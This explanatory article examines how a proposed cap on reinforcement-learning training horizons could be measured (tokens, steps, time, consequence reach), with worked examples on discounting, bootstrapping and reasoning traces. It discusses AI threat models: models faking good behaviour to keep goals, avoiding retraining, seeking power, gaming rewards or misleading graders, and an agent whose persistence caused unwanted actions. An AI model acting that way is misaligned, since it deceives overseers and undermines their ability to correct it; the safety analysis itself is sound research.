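# How to define the training horizon that a limit on reinforcement learning would cap

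## What would a limit on training horizon restrict, and why do some researchers want one?

A horizon cap is a proposed limit on how far into the future an action's effects can count toward an AI model's reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies use this method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, after first training them to predict text. Supporters of a cap would still allow reinforcement learning, but no model could earn reward for effects that come long after the action. They have not agreed on a unit for measuring "long", and the obvious candidates can give very different results for the same training run.

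### Reinforcement learning on a language model

The learner in reinforcement learning is a policy, a rule that picks the next action given what has happened so far. Here the policy is the language model. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) based on the text so far, and sampling software then draws one. An action can be a single token, a whole message, or a tool call, which makes outside software run a search or execute a file, for example. The observation is whatever the software sends back. An environment step is one action and the observation that follows it. Much of what a current model writes is a reasoning trace, text for its own use that it produces before it answers or acts. The trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens between one environment step and the next.

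Developers divide all this activity into episodes. An episode is the stretch that a developer treats as one unit of training, and it usually ends with a reward and a reset. A rollout is one recorded run through an episode. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason through longer problems, describes about the simplest version. The model writes a response of at most H steps, and a verifier, a program that checks the work, gives a reward of 1 if every step up to the one it checks is correct and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends on how the task turned out, with no separate judgement of each step. According to *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026), current training relies heavily on sparse rewards of this kind.

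Search agents also make tool calls. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), the model issues searches, reads the results and earns most of its reward for the final answer. It gets a small bonus for tool calls, but only in runs whose answer scored above zero. Each run must fit in a context budget, which limits how much text the model can work with. If the budget runs out before the model answers, it gets no feedback from the end of the task.

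After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm raises the probability of the actions in the high-scoring ones and lowers the probability of those in the low-scoring ones. If the only reward comes at the end, an early action gets credit for a much later result, whether or not it helped cause it. A horizon cap restricts this credit, but it does not by itself restrict how long the finished model may work for a customer, how much it may write, or what it knows about the future.

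### The argument for a cap

Some kinds of bad behaviour require effort or risk up front and bring a benefit only later. Gathering money, access or computing power takes effort now and helps only once there is time to use them. Avoiding correction is similar, since a model that dodges retraining risks discovery first and benefits afterwards.

Suppose an action reduces reward by *c* now and increases it by *b* after a delay of *d*. If training credits the action with all the reward that follows, the net credit is *b* − *c*, and training strengthens the action when *b* is larger than *c*. If training counts only the reward within a window *h*, and *d* is greater than *h*, the credit is −*c*, and training weakens the action however large *b* is. For example, an agent running a simulated shop might give up 10 in sales today to gain control of a supplier's account, which brings in 200 three weeks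 later. The move scores −10 with a one-day window and +190 with a one-month window. The argument holds whatever the model's character, but *d* and *h* must be in the same unit, and it doesn't apply to a grab for resources that is rewarded within the window.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, described such a limit for an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead. The agent never starts a plan to build new capabilities whose benefits would arrive more than N steps later. Holtman thought the short planning horizon would also make a safe reward function simpler to write. But N is a setting inside the agent's planner, and a language model has no such setting. Its developers can shorten only the horizon over which training rewards the model, and then hope that the model's own planning horizon shortens too.

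In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that models able to influence the world over long periods, such as an AI chief executive, would be very lucrative, but that the tasks used to train them would directly reward acquiring resources and power. Hubinger expects that enough reinforcement learning on such tasks would produce coherent agents with long-term goals, whereas lighter training only draws out a character the model had already learned from text. Most such agents would have a reason to fake good behaviour in training to preserve their goals. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25%, the highest of the three routes considered. In November 2025, Hubinger still found it the most concerning, although developers had not yet done much training of this sort. Carlsmith had similarly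 argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce far-sighted agents by default, and that such agents are more likely to want to keep power once they have it.

These concerns rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, including power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this thesis fall short of what the catastrophe argument needs. The argument needs many agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that power would help with many goals. Agents usually have other goals that hold them back, just as Thorstad does not rob banks even though money would serve most of Thorstad's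 own goals.

The case for a cap withstands some of these objections. Training can reinforce acquiring resources whenever that increases reward within the training horizon, whether or not any agent would go on to take over the world. But the argument that a cap protects against catastrophe requires something close to the stronger claim that an agent would do so.

Measurements so far give the thesis mixed support. Alparslan (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tracked an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on a benchmark for behaviour such as self-preservation, resource acquisition and deception. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0% after the model had learned from worked examples, climbed to 46.1% near step 200 of reinforcement learning, and then fell to 11.8% by the end. The automated judges agreed only moderately, so the levels are uncertain, but the rate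 does not appear to have risen steadily. The training used tasks with rewards that a program can check. In such tasks, a model probably gains little from actions in the outside world that help only much later. If so, the result is weak evidence about the business-running tasks that worry Hubinger.

### Who has argued for short horizons

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes myopic training under the heading "Limited planning horizon". In myopic training, the algorithm makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited time. The paper's example is a coding agent that writes tests and then writes the code those tests will check. If one reward covers both stages, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to exploit. If the training horizon never includes both stages at once, the agent isn't rewarded for writing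 such tests.

They acknowledge that a naive version might yield agents incapable of long-term planning, which would rule out many of the uses people want. To address this, they favour pairing the short horizon with an overseer's approval of each step, a method known as myopic optimization with approval. Later in the paper they note that the technique helps most where an overseer would not have noticed the problem, so it is hard to show that it helped in any given case. They are also concerned with a narrower danger than Hubinger is. They want to stop agents from gaming the reward through multi-step tricks, which can take place within a single afternoon of coding.

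Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman were sceptical about AI takeover. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they argued that the advantage of superior information processing shrinks as the horizon grows, because the real world becomes unpredictable for everyone, and that people assisted by short-term systems could compete with a long-term one. So they suggested that safety research put more emphasis on building equally powerful systems "restricted to short time horizons". They counted even designing a bridge as short-term, along with winning a chess game and picking stocks to maximize next week's return, but not a strategy to maximize a company's value over the next decade. DeepMind's coding agent would be well within Barak and Edelman's limit but would exceed the one in the DeepMind example.

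They also expected long horizons to be hard to train on. If each step carries some chance of a dead end, the share of runs that reach a reward falls exponentially with length. At 1% per step, about 37% of runs get through 100 steps and about 0.004% get through 1,000. The arithmetic still holds, but their remark that reinforcement learning had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings is no longer true. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after its persistence led to unwanted actions, and later restored limited access.

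Others would go further. Michael Cohen and co-authors have proposed regulating long-term planning agents by law. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from December 2024, urges laboratories not to use open-ended reinforcement learning to make models more capable, arguing that rewarding final results trains models to plan ahead. One reply to the post was that developers were rewarding correct answers to set questions, which differs from rewarding changes in the world. That seems right but incomplete, and it suggests that the length of a run and the reach of its effects are separate quantities.

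A cap might also be unnecessary. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026, speaking personally, that developers will not run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories and might reach "a week or a month at most". Shah expects such training to produce a model that cheats for a high score by the end of the week, which is very different from a model that plots to take over. But only cost and convenience keep developers from going beyond a month, and the commercial pressure that Hubinger describes is towards longer tasks. A written cap would matter most if that pressure outweighed cost and convenience.

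### Harm within the window

A system with a short window can still be dangerous. A capable enough agent could do serious damage within hours, and a scheme that pays off the same day fits under almost any cap a developer would accept. Faster systems make this worse because they can plan and do more in an hour, so *d* shrinks while *h* stays the same.

A cap could still remove the reward for slow accumulation, and perhaps change the kind of misaligned model that developers have to defend against. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares "classic schemers", which behave well in training for the sake of some later aim, with models that seek only to score well, such as reward-seekers, which want only the reward for their current actions. Separate copies of a reward-seeker generally share no common goal, and many could be satisfied with little, so they are easier to defend against.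 Redwood still expects them to risk some of the same catastrophes early on, and to pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they are wildly superhuman. It is uncertain whether a cap would push models towards reward-seeking, but if it did, developers would have more time and an easier defence.

A cap also need not rule out long-term projects. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that people can get long-run results from short-horizon systems by asking for one piece of work at a time and judging each piece themselves. The system then works towards the long-run result only in ways that the short-term supervision rewards, which Carlsmith thinks is quite a bit safer than building an AI with a long-term goal. But Carlsmith notes that developers may lack the control over a model's goals that the plan assumes, that the method may be less competitive than training long-horizon systems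 directly, and that people might well train such systems anyway.

### Four ways to measure "short"

Any cap needs a unit, and there are four main candidates.

- **Tokens per episode** counts the text that passes through the model between the start of a task and its end.
- **Environment steps** counts the model's exchanges with something outside itself, so a long stretch of private reasoning adds nothing.
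- **Elapsed time** puts a clock on the episode.
- **Consequence reach** is the longest delay between an action and an event caused by it that changes the training update.

Suppose a model reasons for 100,000 tokens over an hour and sends one sales email, and the developer scores the run a month later by whether the customer renewed. The run's horizon could be measured as 100,000 tokens, one environment step, an hour of work or a month of consequence reach.

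All four describe training, not the resulting model. What training rewards, what a model can do and what it comes to want are separate things. Barak and Edelman point out that GPT-3 was trained to predict one token at a time yet can write long passages, so a short training objective doesn't limit a model to short tasks. A model can likewise draft a ten-year plan because its training text included many, even if it was never rewarded for one.

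A system's goals are harder to predict. Barak and Edelman expect a system to maximize roughly what its training rewarded, though they allow in a footnote that a series of short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals. Shah has no argument that rules out short-term deception generalizing to longer-term goals. A model that already had a long-term goal could also do well on every short episode in order to preserve that goal, and its scores would then look the same as those of a model with no goals beyond the end of the task.

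## How does a learning algorithm decide which later rewards count?

Learning algorithms rarely use the sharp window that the argument for a cap assumed, in which reward within *h* counts in full and later reward doesn't count at all. Most give later rewards less and less weight, and many use estimates in place of rewards they never observed. As a result, consequences that would come long after a run ends can still count.

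### Discounting

Training pushes up the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, each weighted by its delay. If r₀ is the reward that comes with the action and rₖ is the reward *k* steps later, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward counts, although some learners can optimize across episodes even then. At 1, every reward counts equally. A value below 1 keeps the return finite when a task could go on forever. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a task with a fixed time limit doesn't need this protection, so a developer can set γ to 1 and let the end of the episode bound the return.

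Researchers usually describe γ by one of two figures. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the half-life is about 69.

Rewards beyond either figure still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps 0.7%. Discounting changes the earlier condition for strengthening an action from *b* > *c* to γᵈ*b* > *c*, so a large enough payoff can still strengthen the action. If the shop agent gives up 10 in sales to gain 200 later, that trade earns positive credit at γ = 0.99 for any delay up to 298 steps, about three times the effective horizon. If the payoff were 2,000, the limit would be 527 steps.

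The delay *d* is measured in steps, and a step can be any length. If the shop agent acts once a day, a payoff three weeks away is 21 steps off and keeps 81% of its weight, so the trade scores about +152. If the agent acts once a minute with the same γ, that payoff is 30,240 steps off and the trade scores −10.

### A case with real numbers: OpenAI Five

OpenAI (2018) described OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes. The networks acted on every fourth frame, which comes to 7.5 actions a second and about 20,000 steps a game.

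During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. The half-life formula shows an increase from 346 steps to 2,310. At 7.5 steps a second, that is an increase from 46 seconds to a little over five minutes, which matches OpenAI's own figures. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the learning algorithm OpenAI used, was half a second. A change of less than 0.002 in γ made the half-life almost seven times as long, so anyone who reports a discount factor near 1 needs to give several decimal places.

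OpenAI wanted the longer horizon because strategic gains in Dota 2, such as control of the map, often cost gold in the short run. The networks' priorities matched a common professional strategy, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the networks were optimizing over a long horizon. The match is suggestive at best, since an observer can read strategy into a lot of behavior.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the full account of the project, appeared after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions and includes a better test. The researchers took a skilled agent trained at an effective horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). By the end of the project, the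 effective horizon had reached 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. The last increase probably did little, since a second agent, trained from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Throughout, the system learned from much shorter pieces of play. The machines running the games sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, without waiting for a game to finish. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that each update passed error signals back through only 16 steps, about 2.1 seconds. They trained small extra networks, called decoders, to predict coming events from OpenAI Five's internal memory. The decoders could often predict an objective, such as the destruction of a tower, 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

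Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, but some of it may be forecasting, because the decoders also predicted the enemy team's successes, which OpenAI Five was not planning. The win rates are stronger evidence that training on 34-second pieces taught the networks to act for rewards minutes away.

### Value estimates and bootstrapping

A value function V links those short pieces to the distant payoffs. Many algorithms train one alongside the policy to predict the return from a given state if the policy keeps acting as it does now. Where the recorded data ends, the algorithm adds the discounted value estimate for the last state in place of the rewards it did not observe, a step called bootstrapping. In the simplest version, the algorithm records a single reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and treats *r* + γV(*s′*) as the return.

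Bootstrapping carries information about rewards back to earlier states over many updates. In Dota 2, destroying a tower brings a reward, which raises the value estimates for the states just before the tower falls. If one of those states is at the end of an earlier 34-second piece of data, its higher estimate then raises the estimates for the states before it in that piece. After enough updates, an action can get credit for a tower that falls several minutes later, even though no piece of data contains both events.

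### Termination and truncation

Whether the algorithm should add an estimate of later rewards at the end of a run depends on why the run ended. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning environments with separate signals for the two possible reasons. Termination means that the run reached a state that ends the task, such as success or failure. No more reward is available, so the algorithm uses zero as the value of everything afterwards. Truncation means that time ran out although the task could have continued, so the algorithm uses its estimate of the final state's value. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

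The choice between termination and truncation changes what the agent learns to do. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish line counts as termination, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its reward. If it counts as truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, so it drives more safely near the end and earns slightly less within the race.

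Current software treats the distinction in much the same way. In *rl-triton*, Zehnder (2026) sets out the rules for a library that covers seven credit-assignment methods. The methods that use value estimates put in zero after termination and a continuation value after truncation. They also bootstrap where the recorded data ends in the middle of an episode. After a truncated run, the next state in memory belongs to a new episode, so the developer has to supply the right continuation value separately.

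How the software treats the end of a run can greatly change the effect of a horizon cap. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1 now and +5 after 15 steps, γ is 0.99, and the developer stops every run ten steps after the action. If the software treats the stop as termination, the action is worth −1 and training discourages it. If the software treats it as truncation, the algorithm adds an estimate of the value of the state at step 10. The +5 reward is then five steps away, so a correct estimate is 5 × 0.99⁵, or about 4.75. Discounted over the ten steps back to the action, that is about 4.30. After including the initial −1, the action is worth about +3.3, so training encourages it even though no run contains both the action and the +5 reward.

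The value function can learn the estimate of 4.75 only if some runs include the payment at step 15. Runs that start at the beginning and stop at step 10 never reach it, but others might start partway through, say at step 8, after the cost. The state at step 10 must also contain some trace of the action, or the estimate will be the same whether or not the agent took it. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since anything above 1.11, which is less than a quarter of the correct value, gives the action positive credit.

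A cap on episode length therefore does not necessarily cap the horizon. In this example, every run lasts ten steps under either setting, and one flag in the code determines whether training rewards an investment that pays off at step 15. Monte Carlo methods use only the recorded rewards and do not estimate later ones, so a ten-step limit does limit credit to ten steps unless the developer passes reward between the pieces of a longer run.

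### Experiments with time limits

Pardo and colleagues showed the difference in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and every episode ended after three steps at most. They compared three agents with γ = 0.99:

- The standard agent, which treated the time limit as termination and had no information about the time left, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
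- An agent that received the remaining time as an input went for the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed where it was.
- An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit always headed for the goal worth 50, even from cells too far away to reach it within an episode.

The bootstrapping agent learned the best policy for a task with no time limit, even though its training episodes lasted only three steps. This worked because each episode began in a random cell. Episodes that started near the large goal produced value estimates for the cells around it, and those estimates then spread outward across the grid.

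They call the method partial-episode bootstrapping and also tested it on simulated robots. Hopper, a one-legged robot, trained with it on episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a fuller comparison, they trained Hopper and a two-legged robot called Walker on episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. The bootstrapping agents clearly outperformed standard PPO agents.

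The million steps are weak evidence of long-range planning. The comparison used γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. That is shorter than the training episodes and covers less than a second of hopping. To hop for two hours, the robot needs to do little more than repeatedly hop well for the next second. Bootstrapping helped mainly by keeping the robot from learning to expect no reward after the time limit.

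Their third robot task better tests whether an agent learns to pursue rewards beyond the end of a training episode. The agent pushes a cube to a target, earns a reward of 1, and gets a new target elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just long enough to reach one target, while the effective horizon was again 100 steps. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one. Some of that gain may have come from a more consistent learning signal, because without bootstrapping, an agent that can't see the time remaining gets conflicting values for the same state depending on how close the cutoff is. It is harder to explain the three-step grid result that way, because there the agent chose a goal beyond the time limit.

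*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) found the same benefit with a different algorithm, TD3, averaging ten runs per experiment. The gains were largest for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often. Neither study found that bootstrapping works everywhere, and Pardo and colleagues warn that it needs reliable predictions, which an agent may never learn if short episodes from a fixed starting point keep it from exploring enough of the task.

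They also showed what an agent learns when the task really does end at the time limit. A Hopper agent that could observe the remaining time, in episodes of 300 steps, learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The leap added distance, and the fall brought no penalty because the episode was over. In another toy problem, jumping gives a reward of 1 but leads to a trap that gives -1 on every later step, so the best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment.

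A hard cutoff poses a problem for supporters of a cap because it removes the penalty for distant harm along with the reward for distant gains. Under such a cutoff, training gives the shop agent no incentive to avoid wrecking next month's sales for a gain today. Bootstrapping at the cutoff restores both the penalty and the reward.

### γ and λ

Algorithms with a value function often have another setting, λ, which is easy to confuse with a discount factor. It is part of a method called generalized advantage estimation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analyzed the method and tested it on simulated walking robots. OpenAI Five also used it.

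An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's usual behavior in the same state. To estimate it, the algorithm first computes a prediction error at every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value that the algorithm had predicted. The algorithm then adds up the errors that follow the action:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

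With λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the algorithm relies on the value function for everything after the first reward. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus the starting estimate. Settings between 0 and 1 mix the two. Using observed rewards adds noise, because much of what happens after an action is unrelated to it, while using the value function adds its own errors.

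Although γ and λ multiply each other in the formula, only γ changes which action training favors when the value function is accurate. Lowering λ changes how the algorithm works out an action's value, but doesn't shorten the horizon. The example of the action that brings a reward of −1 immediately and +5 after 15 steps shows this, with the time limit removed and the starting estimate left out because it is the same for every action. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the action is worth −1 + 4.3, or +3.3. With λ = 0, the algorithm adds the immediate −1 to 0.99 times the next state's value of 4.34, which again gives +3.3. If the developer lowers γ to 0.8 instead, the action is worth −1 + 5 × 0.8¹⁵, or −0.82, whatever λ is.

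Schulman and colleagues state that setting γ below 1 biases the update, relative to the undiscounted total, however accurate the value function is, whereas setting λ below 1 biases it only when the value function is inaccurate. Real value functions are always somewhat inaccurate, so a low λ can make an algorithm miss distant rewards. But a low λ is no basis for a cap, because the algorithm would miss fewer of those rewards as its value function improved.

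They treat γ as a way to reduce noise in the updates, not as part of the agent's goal, which they take to be maximizing total undiscounted reward. The engineer's reason for using γ makes little difference to a horizon cap, because an update with discount γ largely drops effects that arrive much later than 1/(1−γ) steps after the action.

Their robot experiments also show that a task can run much longer than the horizon used in training. A simulated biped learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99, developing a fast and stable gait. Each time step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the effective horizon was one to two seconds, while episodes lasted up to 20 seconds.

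In OpenAI Five, λ stayed at 0.95 while the effective horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds. At that setting, prediction errors count for only about 20 steps after an action, or 2.7 seconds. Berner and colleagues give this as the reason why cutting the data into 256-step pieces lost relatively little. The same training system therefore had at least five different lengths that someone could call its horizon:

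| Length | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Error signals passing back through the network | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Prediction errors counted under λ | about 20 | 2.7 seconds |
| One piece of training data | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Effective horizon from the final γ | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| A whole game | about 20,000 | about 45 minutes |

Only the 14-minute figure measures how far into the future rewards counted when the networks were trained. A developer could shorten any of the first three without changing it.

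### Shortening the algorithm's horizon without shortening the agent's

Engineers sometimes have good reason to do that. Each bootstrapped estimate contains some error, and part of that error carries over into the estimate before it, which also has error of its own. If a reward is thousands of steps away, its value has to pass through thousands of estimates, and the errors can build up until the signal is useless.

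Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this explanation in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behavior. They began with an artificial task called a combination lock, a row of states that each have one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end.

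The experiment compared two versions of the same algorithm on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One version bootstrapped after every step, and the other added up 64 steps of recorded reward before it bootstrapped. On the longest lock, this meant a value passed through about 64 estimates instead of about 4,096. The correct values were the same for both versions, and γ was 1, so reward at the end of the lock counted in full. The one-step version's performance dropped faster as the locks grew longer. Its value estimates were also much further from the truth, even though its step-by-step prediction errors were similar. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all.

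The main experiments used four hard simulated robotics tasks. In three of them, a robot arm had to rearrange many cubes or solve one of two button puzzles. In the fourth, a humanoid had to find its way through a giant maze. Park and colleagues generated up to a billion recorded steps for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. One of the methods improved substantially on many tasks when Park and colleagues changed only how many steps of reward it added up before bootstrapping.

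They also built a method called SHARSA, which uses two policies. The high-level policy picks a subgoal some steps ahead, using a value function that still accounts for the final goal, and the low-level policy chooses the movements to reach that subgoal. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks.

"Horizon reduction" in this sense shortens the chain of estimates between an action and a distant reward, which makes the agent better at pursuing that reward. It is therefore almost the opposite of a horizon cap. A developer could truthfully report a 64-fold cut in the horizon of its value learning while making long-range behavior easier to train.

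The evidence is limited because the tasks were simulated and deliberately simplified, and most results rest on four random seeds. No method mastered all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data. Park and colleagues say that using two levels of policy reduces the build-up of errors but does not eliminate it. Long chains of estimates therefore remain a practical obstacle to rewarding distant consequences by bootstrapping, though researchers are trying to remove it.

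## Is a reasoning trace of 100,000 tokens a short episode or a long one?

Much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses no value function, which avoids long chains of estimates. The model writes a whole response, a program or another model scores it, and the algorithm applies that one score to every token. For a math answer preceded by 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the reward is one step from the start if the whole response counts as one action, and 100,000 steps away if each token does. Both descriptions are correct, and under common settings they produce the same training update.

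### One action or 100,000

Developers treat a 100,000-token trace as either 100,000 actions or one. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that PPO treats each token as an action, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, treats the whole response as a single action. The single-action description works because software just adds each token to the text, so nothing uncertain happens between tokens. Researchers call this a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice, gets one reward and stops.

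Han and Hu (2026) give the per-token description in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The whole reward comes at the token that marks the end of the response, and there is no discounting.

The two descriptions match because of how a language model assigns probabilities. Its probability of writing a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

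log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its overall probability is 0.1. The three logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

REINFORCE multiplies the reward R by the gradient of the log-probability, written ∇ log π, which is the change in the model's parameters that raises that probability fastest. If the whole response is one action, the update is

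R · ∇ log π(y | x)

If each token is an action, the algorithm multiplies each token's gradient by Gₜ, the return that follows that token:

Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, Gₜ equals R for every token. R then comes outside the sum, and the remaining terms add up to the gradient of log π(y | x), so the two updates are identical. *ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training models through conversations of several messages, proves a related result. For any model that writes one token at a time, every state shared by the paper's message-level and token-level descriptions has the same value in both.

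Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, shows how this works in a large training run. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and the algorithm measures how far each response's reward is above or below the group average, in standard deviations. Every token in a response gets that same number, however long the response is. If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two gets about +1.73 and every token in the other six gets about −0.58.

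With discounting, treating each token as an action is no longer equivalent to treating the whole response as one action. If γ = 0.9999 per token, the first token of a 100,000-token response gets about 0.005% of the final reward, and a token 10,000 places from the end gets 37%. If the whole response is one action, the same γ has no effect, because the reward arrives with the action. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) uses separate discount factors for tokens within an action and for the gap between actions. A rule that capped γ without specifying which factor it meant could remove nearly all the credit for early reasoning, or none of it.

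The match is also only approximate when the responses come from a slightly different version of the model than the one the algorithm is updating. This often happens because developers generate text with separate software or a slightly older copy of the model. They correct for the mismatch by weighting the data by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For a whole response, that ratio is the product of the token ratios, so small differences can build up. If every token's ratio were 1.0001, the product over 100,000 tokens would be about 22,000. Han and Hu show that correcting each token separately is more stable but optimizes an approximation of the original objective. With either correction, the final reward still multiplies every token's gradient, so the choice between them doesn't shorten the horizon.

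### What a long trace rewards

We therefore can't tell whether a long trace is a long episode by counting its actions. It is more useful to ask which behavior scores higher because of what happens later in the trace.

One such behavior is dividing a limited budget. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tested this by chaining math problems. The researchers took problems with whole-number answers and replaced a number in the second problem with a variable that depended on the answer to the first. If the first answer was 12 and the second problem contained the number 20, the text would define the variable as the first answer plus 8. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of problems, allowing responses of up to 40,000 tokens and rewarding only the last answer.

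Before this training, the model solved 16.4% of pairs made from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised that only to 16.7%, but training on pairs raised it to 34.1%. The pair-trained model also did better on single AIME problems, scoring 65.4% against 57.9% for the model trained on single problems. The researchers found that models without such training often used too much of their budget on some problems or stopped before answering them all. Training on chains improved how they divided the budget, so the reward for the last answer had changed how the model handled a problem much earlier in the response.

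Training on long traces also rewards trying an approach and dropping it when it fails. A failed approach only uses up tokens, so a model that changes course can outscore one that sticks with its first idea. Microsoft AI added a length penalty proportional to the response's share of the maximum length multiplied by the fraction of attempts at the problem that succeed. A response that uses half the limit has a penalty factor of 0.4 on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, and 0.05 on one it solves 10% of the time. This encourages the model to keep going on hard problems and stop early on easy ones. The penalty lowers the score of the whole response, so unlike a discount, it doesn't give early tokens a smaller share of the credit.

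A model can also leave notes for its later reasoning, such as a list of cases it has already ruled out. Writing the list takes tokens now and saves effort later. Supporters of a horizon cap worry about this kind of trade, but here the benefit is a better answer to the current question.

The training does not reward gaining influence over anything outside the trace, provided that nothing outside it changes before the program grades the answer. More money or computer access would not change the grade on a math problem. If the model wrote a plan to buy servers in the middle of a correct solution, the update would strengthen those tokens too, because every token shares the score. But the plan would not help make the answer correct, so over many traces it would appear about as often in below-average responses as in above-average ones, and the credit would roughly cancel out.

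The condition fails if the model can use tools during the trace, since its actions can then change files, accounts or other people's behavior. It also weakens when another model does the grading, because a response can earn reward by misleading the grader. Microsoft AI used AI judges and learned reward models for some of its tasks. Even then, a misleading answer can earn reward only when the grader reads it, which could be seconds after the model finishes.

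### The case for counting tokens anyway

There are still reasons to worry about long traces. A model that works on one problem for 100,000 tokens gets practice at sticking to a goal, recovering from setbacks and ignoring distractions. Those skills might carry over to goals that take months. Carlsmith argues that training on many sequential steps tends to produce far-sighted agents, which could apply to long traces if each step of reasoning counts as one of those steps.

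*R-HORIZON* offers some evidence that persistence carries over to longer tasks. Training on chains of four problems raised accuracy on chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%, while training on single problems lowered it to 8.4%. But the longer chains were still math problems in a single response, so the result shows that a skill extends to longer work of the same kind. It is not evidence that the model came to care about anything beyond the answer.

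People also can't check that much text. A trace of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, which takes about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. A training batch of 1,000 such traces would take one person about 5,000 hours. A developer could have other models read them, but a plan spread across a long trace might be harder for any reader to spot than one in a short response.

A plan's subject is separate from the delay before its reward. A model can outline a ten-year plan in 300 tokens or spend 100,000 tokens on a single chess position. If a program grades the chess move as soon as the trace ends, training gives the model no incentive to influence what happens next year, however long the trace is.

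This seems right about incentives, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about ability. If a model had learned a long-term goal elsewhere, practice at sustained work would help it pursue that goal. A limit on trace length might therefore make a dangerous model less capable, which is a separate benefit from removing the reward for long-range planning. It would also make the model worse at harmless work that needs long reasoning.

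### Looking ahead without being rewarded for it

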